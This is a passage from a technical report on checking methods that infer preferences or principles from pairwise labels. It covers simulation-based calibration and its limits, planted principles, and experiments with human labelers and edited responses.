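Checking several quantities can help locate a mistake. Cook and colleagues deliberately used 5 instead of $5^2$ as a prior variance in one step of a program. With only 20 simulated datasets, the results were extreme for the parameter computed in that step and for a ratio that included it, which indicated which step was wrong.

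### When the simulator is wrong

SBC compares a program with a simulator that makes the same assumptions. If both assume something false about human labelers, the ranks will be uniform, but the stated confidence can still be wrong. Talts and colleagues say that SBC checks only the computation and does not guarantee that the model is rich enough to capture the truth.

In the example, the simulator draws 30 independent labels. Suppose the real labels come from three people who judged ten pairs each, and labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.11. A standard formula for grouped data divides the effective number of labels by

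$$1 + (10-1) \times 0.11 \approx 2.$$

The 30 labels then contain roughly as much information about people in general as 15 independent labels. The usual Beta posterior would pass SBC, but it would be about as overconfident as if the program had counted each pair twice.

The experimenter can test for this by giving each artificial labeler a different preference in the simulator and leaving the program unchanged. The distribution of ranks for the population average should then become U-shaped. With human labels, she can also check whether datasets simulated from the fitted model resemble the real one, for example in how much labelers differ.

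### Programs that ignore the data

A program can also pass SBC without learning anything. Suppose it returns the uniform prior whatever the labels are. The true value also comes from the uniform prior, so its rank among the draws is uniform. The program's 90% interval is always 5% to 95%, which contains the true value 90% of the time.

A program that computes the correct posterior from only the first ten pairs would also pass. The rank of $\theta$ alone can't reveal that the program discarded two thirds of the data.

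Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) showed in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that this limit, which many researchers regarded as basic to SBC, comes from ranking only parameters. The experimenter can instead rank a *test quantity* $f(\theta, y)$ that depends on both the parameter and the data. She computes it for the true value and for each draw, using the same simulated dataset, and counts how many draws give a lower result, breaking ties at random. If the posterior is correct, the rank is uniform for any such quantity.

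Modrák and colleagues recommend the likelihood of the whole dataset as a default. In the example, this is

$$f(\theta, k) = \theta^k (1-\theta)^{30-k}.$$

The observed number of wins is usually fairly probable under the true value but not under a random draw from the prior. If the program returns the prior, the true value will therefore have a higher likelihood than about nine in ten draws on average, and the ranks will cluster at the high end.

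In their own simulations with a different model, the likelihood needed only a handful of datasets to expose a program that returned the prior, and about 20 to expose one that ignored one of three data points. When a program ignored one of 20 data points, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 datasets, but the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the error fairly quickly. An experimenter who suspects that a program skips some pairs should therefore also compute the likelihood of those pairs separately.

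Modrák and colleagues prove that for any wrong posterior, some test quantity will reveal the error, but the one they construct requires the correct posterior, so nobody can use it in practice. As a test quantity, the likelihood doesn't catch every mistake quickly. In a case from a Stan user forum where an exponent in the code was off by one, the rank of one parameter revealed the mistake much sooner than the likelihood did.

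### Checking calibration near the real data

Another limit is that SBC averages over the whole prior. With a uniform prior, a tenth of the simulated labelers follow the principle more than 90% of the time, but such consistency may be rare among people. The average could also miss a program's overconfidence if it occurs only in a small region, and errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the posterior from the real data as the new prior. Suppose the response satisfying the principle won 21 of 30 real pairs. The experimenter draws a value from Beta(22, 10), say 64%, and uses it to simulate 30 new labels. If 18 of these are wins, she gives the program all 60 labels, 39 of them wins. The correct posterior is now Beta(40, 22), and she ranks the 64% among draws from the program's posterior. She then repeats the procedure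 with other draws from Beta(22, 10).

The program that counts pairs twice would fail this test too, though less obviously. Its 90% intervals would contain the drawn value roughly 82% of the time.

Säilynoja and colleagues tested two mathematically equivalent ways of writing a model with 50 groups of five observations. Ordinary SBC, run for 500 rounds, showed no problem with either. They then ran the new version on two particular datasets. Each way of writing the model failed on a different dataset, so the better choice depended on the data.

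The reverse can also happen. In a model of lynx and hare populations, ordinary SBC detected signs of miscalibration, but the version based on the historical data detected none. The prior included many implausible populations that the program handled badly. These populations also slowed the test down. Ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250 rounds, while the new version took 2.5 hours for 500.

Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a biased program would stay consistent as the data grow. But a program that always returns the prior does stay consistent, so it would pass this version too if the experimenter ranked only $\theta$. They detect such a program by also ranking the likelihood.

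Modrák and colleagues mention the simpler option of running ordinary SBC and looking only at simulated datasets that resemble the real one, such as those with 18 to 24 wins. This requires no new kind of fit but discards most of the simulations. If a check finds a problem, the simulations may also help fix it. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses them to adjust a program's intervals to be roughly calibrated.

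### Regressions on principle weights

SBC suits any method that returns a posterior over the weights of known principles. In the earlier test design, the experimenter fixed the weights for sources, tables, greetings and bold type. For SBC, she would instead draw all four from the prior, generate labels for the 1,000 pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, fit the regression and rank each drawn weight among its posterior samples. She can reuse the same responses in every repetition and regenerate only the labels. Fitting four weights is fast, so 1,000 repetitions are practical.

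She should also rank the difference between the weights for sources and bold type. The response with the source usually has the bold type as well, so the labels determine the sum of the two weights more precisely than the split between them. In the correct posterior, a higher weight for one goes with a lower weight for the other. Some fast approximations treat the weights as independent and so understate the uncertainty about which trait matters more. Modrák and colleagues simulated a similar error, in which each parameter's own posterior was correct but the correlation between them was missing. The ranks of the individual parameters looked fine, but the ranks of the difference and the likelihood revealed the problem.

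Another useful test quantity is the weight of the principle the method ranks first. Researchers tend to report their strongest findings, which chance often exaggerates in an ordinary analysis. If the prior is right, a correct posterior stays calibrated even for a principle chosen by looking at the data, so the rank of that principle's true weight among the posterior draws should also be uniform.

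The regression used by Movva and colleagues estimates a coefficient for each feature without a prior, so a researcher would need to add priors before running SBC. The test would then check the coefficients and their uncertainty, but not the written descriptions, which the regression doesn't use.

### Published applications

No published study appears to have applied SBC to a reward model or to a method that returns principles as text. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) contains the closest application, which uses SBC to test a statistical model of choices among uncertain options. The model estimates a decision maker's beliefs, her values and how consistently she chooses the option with the highest expected value. Helzner later fitted models of this type to choices that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made about insurance claims and gambles.

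In 999 simulations, the ranks were consistent with uniformity for all three kinds of parameter. But the posteriors for beliefs and values were barely narrower than the priors, because different combinations of the two explain the same choices. Only the posteriors for the consistency parameter were narrow enough to be useful. The wide posteriors may still be correct, since the data contain little information about beliefs and values. A researcher should report how much the posterior narrowed as well as whether it passed simulation-based calibration.

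Several reward-learning methods already produce posteriors that SBC could test. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) starts with a uniform prior over reward weights and updates it after each choice between two trajectories, using almost the same formula as the regression above. *Mavrl* (2026) uses a neural network to learn a posterior over reward functions from several kinds of feedback. If the network can process new simulated datasets without retraining, SBC would take little compute. Säilynoja and colleagues say it takes only seconds with networks of that kind.

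The test would be harder to set up for *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026). Its model reads example preferences and returns a Beta distribution for the chance that one response beats another. SBC requires drawing from the prior, but the paper describes the true prior as having no simple form. An experimenter could substitute a different prior, but would then be testing the model under that assumption.

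Researchers in this area have used checks other than simulation-based calibration. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) measures whether predictions are calibrated, for example whether choices predicted with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. This check is useful, but a method can predict choices well and still be too sure of its weights, such as when two traits always occur together.

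*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers what objectives a language model is following and reports how much the posterior narrows as evidence accumulates. Narrowing alone is weak evidence of a good method, because counting every pair twice also narrows the posterior.

*Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026), which ranks Indian states and territories, performs all but one step of SBC. It draws true scores from the prior, simulates 130 comparisons for each pair of states, refits the model and measures the largest error in the estimated scores. Ranking each true score among the posterior draws would have tested the stated uncertainty as well.

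### Methods that return sentences

Inverse Constitutional AI returns a list of principles without the probability that each is correct, so there is no posterior to check. An experimenter can instead run it several times on the same data and treat the share of runs that return a principle as the stated confidence in it. She can then compare that confidence with the *hit rate*, the share of principles with that confidence that she planted in the data.

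Suppose she writes a list of 15 principles and makes 100 datasets, planting three randomly chosen principles in each. She runs the method ten times per dataset and matches the returned sentences to her list, counting repeated sentences in a run only once. The results might look like this:

| Runs that returned the principle | Cases | Planted | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 of 10 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
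| 5–8 of 10 | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| 1–4 of 10 | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| None | 850 | 30 | 4% |

A principle that appears in nearly every run would be right only 75% of the time, so a user who read its frequency as 95% confidence would be overconfident. The experimenter could publish a table of hit rates by frequency, and users whose data resemble hers could look up the hit rate for a principle they find.

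This is a much weaker check than SBC because no theorem guarantees that the two columns should match. Agreement between runs measures a method's stability. If the language model gives the same output every time, each principle it returns has a frequency of 100%, whether or not the principle is correct. Drawing a new random sample of the pairs for each run would make the frequency reflect some of the uncertainty in the data, but it would not remove a bias that affects every run, such as a tendency to return "select the clearer response".

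A method can also pass this check without using the data, just as returning the prior passes simulation-based calibration. If a method ignored the labels and picked three of the 15 principles at random, it would return each one in about 20% of runs, and 20% of the principles would be planted. Its frequencies would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if planted, 0 if not), can detect this problem. The random method would score $0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16$, while a method that always returned exactly the planted principles would score 0.

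A developer could also ask the language model to state a probability for each principle. The same table would show whether those probabilities can be trusted, and this would require only one run per dataset.

An annotator can also apply the returned sentences to every pair, so that a regression can estimate a posterior for each sentence's weight. SBC can then test the regression, but not whether the list is complete. Suppose the method returned only the rule about bold type in the earlier design. The regression would give bold type a weight of about 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.1, although its planted weight was zero. SBC would not reveal this error if the simulator also used only the returned list. To detect it, the experimenter has to simulate the labels from all the principles she planted and use the method to generate a new list each time.

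## Checking synthetic results against human judgments

A method that recovers every principle planted in synthetic data may still fail on human labels, much as causal discovery methods that did well on simulated graphs performed worse than expected on real interventions. Experimenters can test for this while keeping some of the control they had over artificial labelers, for example by giving people a rule to follow. With less control, the labels become more like ordinary human preferences, but the results become harder to interpret.

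### People who follow a stated rule

The closest human equivalent of a planted principle is an instruction. An experimenter can ask one group to pick the kinder response in each pair and another to pick the more formal one, then run a method on each set of labels. This tests whether the method identifies what caused the choices, because the experimenter knows at least one reason for them. People also add complications that a program doesn't, because they interpret "kind" differently, lose concentration and let their own tastes influence their choices.

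Findeis and colleagues came close to this design with the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. They ran Inverse Constitutional AI with GPT-4o-mini on 100 labeled pairs from each part and tested the resulting constitutions on 1,000 other pairs from each. The constitutions reproduced the labels from their own part better than the model did without a constitution, but they worked poorly on the other part. Those from the harmlessness part all had principles against promoting illegal actions, while those from the helpfulness part often concerned a helpful tone and engaging the user.

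The method therefore extracted something relevant from only 100 human labels. But the two parts also contain different conversations, so differences between the constitutions may partly reflect the topics. And "helpful" is so broad that many principles would seem to match it. A better test would randomly assign people to one instruction or the other and show both groups the same pairs. Any systematic difference between the constitutions would then come from the instructions.

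Labels collected for a known goal can contain other patterns too. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found the penalty for harmful compliance mentioned earlier and an equally large one for deflecting or expressing uncertainty, which fit the dataset's goals of harmlessness and helpfulness. But they also found that ending with a generic question such as "Anything else?" and mentioning children each raised a response's win rate by 8 points. Counting every pattern the experimenter didn't plant as false would penalize a method for detecting real habits of the labelers. If a pattern appears under both instructions, it probably comes from the labelers or the responses.

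Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, built a known quality ranking into the responses instead. For 30 legal tasks, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels by asking for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. Fifty-one lawyers then evaluated the answers, and in 1,530 comparisons they chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

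Language models judged the same material, so we can compare their labels directly with human ones. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the planted order in 89.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 59.9%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a method would need about five times as many labels from the lawyers as from Claude to detect the same order.

The lawyers were not necessarily wrong when they departed from the planted order. Those with four to seven years of experience followed it in 74.3% of comparisons, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. These groups are small, but the most experienced lawyers may have valued something other than the six qualities.

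The lawyers also scored answers against criteria written by legal experts, which is closer to following a rule. The higher-level answer scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. On individual criteria, two answers from different levels got the same points in about three quarters of comparisons. The criteria may have been a poor match for the planted qualities, although 80% of a sample of 84 criteria corresponded to at least one of those qualities. Constitutions also divide a judgment into explicit criteria, so a constitution may work well on labels that a program made from such criteria and still miss differences that people notice when they compare whole answers.

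### A known principle among real labels

An experimenter can also add a principle to existing human labels. She takes a random share of the pairs to which the principle applies and sets each label to the response the principle favors. The other labels stay the same, so the method has to find the added principle among real preferences, with real noise and correlations.

The bias study by Findeis and colleagues provides realistic starting figures. In PRISM, the rule favoring "a definitive stance without nuance" applied to 31.2% of 7,490 pairs and matched the label on 49.1% of those, so participants had no clear preference either way. In a random sample of 1,000 pairs, the rule would apply to about 312. If the experimenter sets the label in a share $f$ of these, the rule's expected accuracy is

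$$a(f) = 0.491(1-f) + f = 0.491 + 0.509f.$$

Suppose the method tests 400 candidates and sets the cutoff so that there is a 5% chance that at least one unrelated candidate passes. To pass, a candidate that applies to 312 pairs must match at least about 60.4% of their labels. In the full dataset, the planted rule applies to about 2,337 pairs, so the cutoff is about 53.8%. The table shows how often the planted rule would pass.

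| Share of applicable pairs set to the rule | Labels changed per 1,000 pairs | Expected accuracy | Chance of detection with 1,000 pairs | Chance of detection with 7,490 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 49.1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 5% | 8 | 51.6% | Under 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 16 | 54.2% | 1% | 66% |
| 15% | 24 | 56.7% | 9% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 32 | 59.3% | 34% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 48 | 64.4% | 93% | Over 99% |
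| 40% | 64 | 69.5% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With 1,000 pairs, the method would usually miss a preference that decided a fifth of the relevant choices. The experimenter can compare the predicted detection rates with the method's actual results. If the method finds the rule in only 40% of runs when the table predicts 93%, sample size doesn't explain the shortfall. The discoverer may never have proposed the rule, or a later step may have dropped it.

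These figures assume that the annotator testing the rule casts the same votes the experimenter used to change the labels. Suppose the experimenter sets 30% of the applicable labels. If a different annotator picks the same response on only 80% of the changed pairs, the expected accuracy falls from 64.4% to 58.4%, and the chance of detection falls from 93% to about 23%.

Labelers' existing preferences also affect the result. PRISM participants disliked vague answers, and a rule favoring such answers matched only 26.1% of the labels where it applied. To cancel this dislike, an experimenter would have to set about 32% of those labels to favor the vague answer. She should therefore plant several principles, some that agree with the labelers' existing preferences and some that conflict with them.

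This design mainly tests the descriptive claim, because it shows whether a method can find a known regularity in human data. The experimenter knows the reason only for the labels she set. Those labels always follow the rule, whereas a person who likes firm answers might still reject one that is wrong. PRISM also records who made each choice, so she could set all the applicable labels of a random 10% of its 1,396 participants, then check whether the method can distinguish a strong preference in a few people from a weak one in many.

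### Edits that change one feature

An experimenter can test the causal claim about uninstructed people by editing a response and asking them to choose again. In one pair from Community Alignment, the user wanted outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying secondhand for sustainability. Movva and colleagues suspect that labelers rejected such responses because the advice was irrelevant. The experimenter could add a sentence about sustainability to one copy of the winning response and an equally irrelevant sentence about the history of the tuxedo to another. If both additions lowered the response's chance of winning by the same amount, irrelevance would be the better explanation.

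However, an edit rarely changes only one thing. An added sentence makes the response longer, and a language model asked to make a text warmer may also correct its grammar or remove a caveat.

Among the legal answers, the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so only about 11 of the 1,530 could help separate quality from length. The lawyers chose the higher-level answer about as often in the comparisons with the smallest gaps in length (64.0%) as in those with the largest (65.7%), so the size of the gap didn't reveal the problem.

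Yang and colleagues then had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the lengths reversed. They kept each excellent answer and regenerated the weaker one to be longer by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new weaker answer had about 2,000. The share of choices favoring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

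They estimated the role of length with a simple model, in which $L$ is the advantage from being longer and $Q$ is the advantage from everything else:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

Solving the two equations gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$ percentage points. Length therefore accounts for about two thirds of the excellent answers' original 20.3-point advantage, although the share due to everything else could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

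In the model, regenerating the weaker answer reverses the effect of length and changes nothing else. But an answer with twice as many words probably contains more analysis, which the lawyers may have wanted. A regenerated answer of the original length would show the effect of regeneration alone, and one padded with repetition would help separate the effect of length from that of content.

Edited pairs like these are also a demanding test of a constitution's predictions, because length and precise analysis are no longer correlated in them. A constitution favoring precise analysis and one favoring length would make nearly the same predictions on the original comparisons but opposite predictions on the edited pairs.

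### Changed labels and retrained models

In the LMArena experiment described earlier, Movva and colleagues kept the responses unchanged but reversed 1,000 labels on refusals of unsafe requests. A reward model's safety accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The more labels they reversed, the more accuracy rose.

Recalculating the leaderboard ratings with the reversed labels moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro.

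This is good evidence that the feature identifies labels that train a reward model to penalize refusals, but it doesn't show why people voted against the refusals. Some voters may have wanted the forbidden content, and others may have found the refusals preachy. The retrained model would be the same whichever reason was more common, because the responses and labels are the same.

LMArena voters also disliked responses that avoided sexual content. This effect remained after the researchers removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused, so the voters' dislike of refusals can't fully explain it.

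A principle can also pass the retraining test when it only correlates with the real one. In the earlier design, the response with a source usually also had bold type. If an experimenter reversed the labels on pairs that differed in bold type, a reward model trained on them would probably learn to penalize both traits, even though bold type never influenced the labeler. Retraining thus supports the descriptive claim and shows what a model learns from the data, but it can't establish the causal claim about labelers.

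Two controls would make the result more informative. Reversing 1,000 random labels would show how much of the change depends on choosing the right pairs. Reversing 1,000 refusals found by searching for phrases such as "I can't assist" would show whether the feature was better than a much simpler method.

### People's own explanations

People can also explain why they chose a response. In the Community Alignment comparison described earlier, 60.4% of written explanations matched an active feature, compared with 33.3% for inactive features. Each feature matched between 32 and 866 of the 5,000 explanations, so a few common features don't account for the whole result.

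The matches are less informative about preferences than they seem. Movva and colleagues told the judge, GPT-5, to ignore direction, so an explanation praising a trait could match a feature that lowered the win rate. For example, one labeler liked a restaurant recommendation partly because it mentioned local and sustainable ingredients. The judge could count that explanation as support for the sustainability feature, even though sustainability lowered win rates in the dataset as a whole.

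Active features are also the ones that distinguish the two responses, so someone who merely describes the response she chose will tend to mention them, whether or not they influenced her. A stricter test would compare active features that strongly predict choices with active features that don't. If explanations matched both groups equally often, the result would support the descriptions of the responses but not the estimated preferences.

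The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson raised a more basic objection in 1977, when they argued that people often misreport what influenced their judgments. A labeler who chose an answer because it was longer might sincerely say that it was clearer. A language model asked to explain the same choice might give the same wrong explanation, because clarity is a plausible reason for choosing an answer.

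This risk is greater for Inverse Constitutional AI, where a model infers possible motives, than for features learned from the responses alone. In either case, people's explanations are only self-reported evidence of what caused their choices. An experimenter can test how reliable these reports are by secretly lengthening some responses, measuring the effect on people's choices, and checking how often their explanations mention length.

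### People who correct inferred preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct a system's inferences about them. They preregistered two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and one on films with 449. Each participant made 20 choices. In two of the three groups, the system showed three inferences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One of these groups could confirm or remove each inference, and the other could change its strength on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

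The researchers then compared two models of each participant, one fitted to the choices alone and one that also used the corrections. The table shows how much using the corrections improved accuracy on held-out choices. The effect size is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains across participants. The last column shows how much participants preferred the corrected summary of their tastes, on a six-point scale where positive scores favor it.

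| Choices and type of correction | Gain in accuracy (points) | Effect size | Preference for corrected summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, confirm or remove | +4.5 | 0.39 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +2.3 | 0.17 | +0.64 |
| Films, confirm or remove | −0.7 | −0.08 | +1.07 |
| Films, choose a level | +2.6 | 0.24 | +1.37 |

Accuracy gains are the test of the predictive claim, and three of the four are statistically significant but modest. People's approval of the summaries is a poor substitute for this test. Participants judged summaries made with the settings in use during the experiment, while the table's accuracy figures use settings that the researchers chose afterwards by cross-validation. With the original settings, the film summaries, which people liked most, came with gains of only 0.1 and 0.5 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

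Approval is also weak evidence for the causal claim, because people may not know what influenced them and the system suggested an answer each time by preselecting a level.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also ran this procedure on the simulated people described earlier, in groups of 50. These people corrected the inferences according to their planted weights, with a 10% chance of an error on each inference. The simulations used the original settings, so we can compare their results directly with the human results at those settings.

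| Gain in accuracy (points) | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, ten named dimensions instead of random ones | +6.5 | +7.3 |
| Films, ten named dimensions instead of random ones | +9.6 | +4.6 |
| Dilemmas, confirm or remove | +3.7 | +1.8 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +5.7 | +1.1 |
| Films, confirm or remove | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Films, choose a level | +1.2 | +0.5 |

The simulations correctly predicted that the named dimensions would beat random ones for both kinds of choice, but they overstated the benefit of corrections in all four cases. For dilemmas, simulated corrections helped more when they involved choosing a level, while real people's corrections helped slightly more when they could only confirm or remove an inference.

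That reversal could be chance, because the simulated results are noisy. The advantage of the named dimensions on dilemmas was 6.5 points in one simulated group, 5.4 in another and 2.2 in the third, although all three groups made choices in the same way. The consistent overstatement is harder to attribute to chance. The simulated people knew their own weights and reported them correctly apart from random slips, and real people may not be able to do either.
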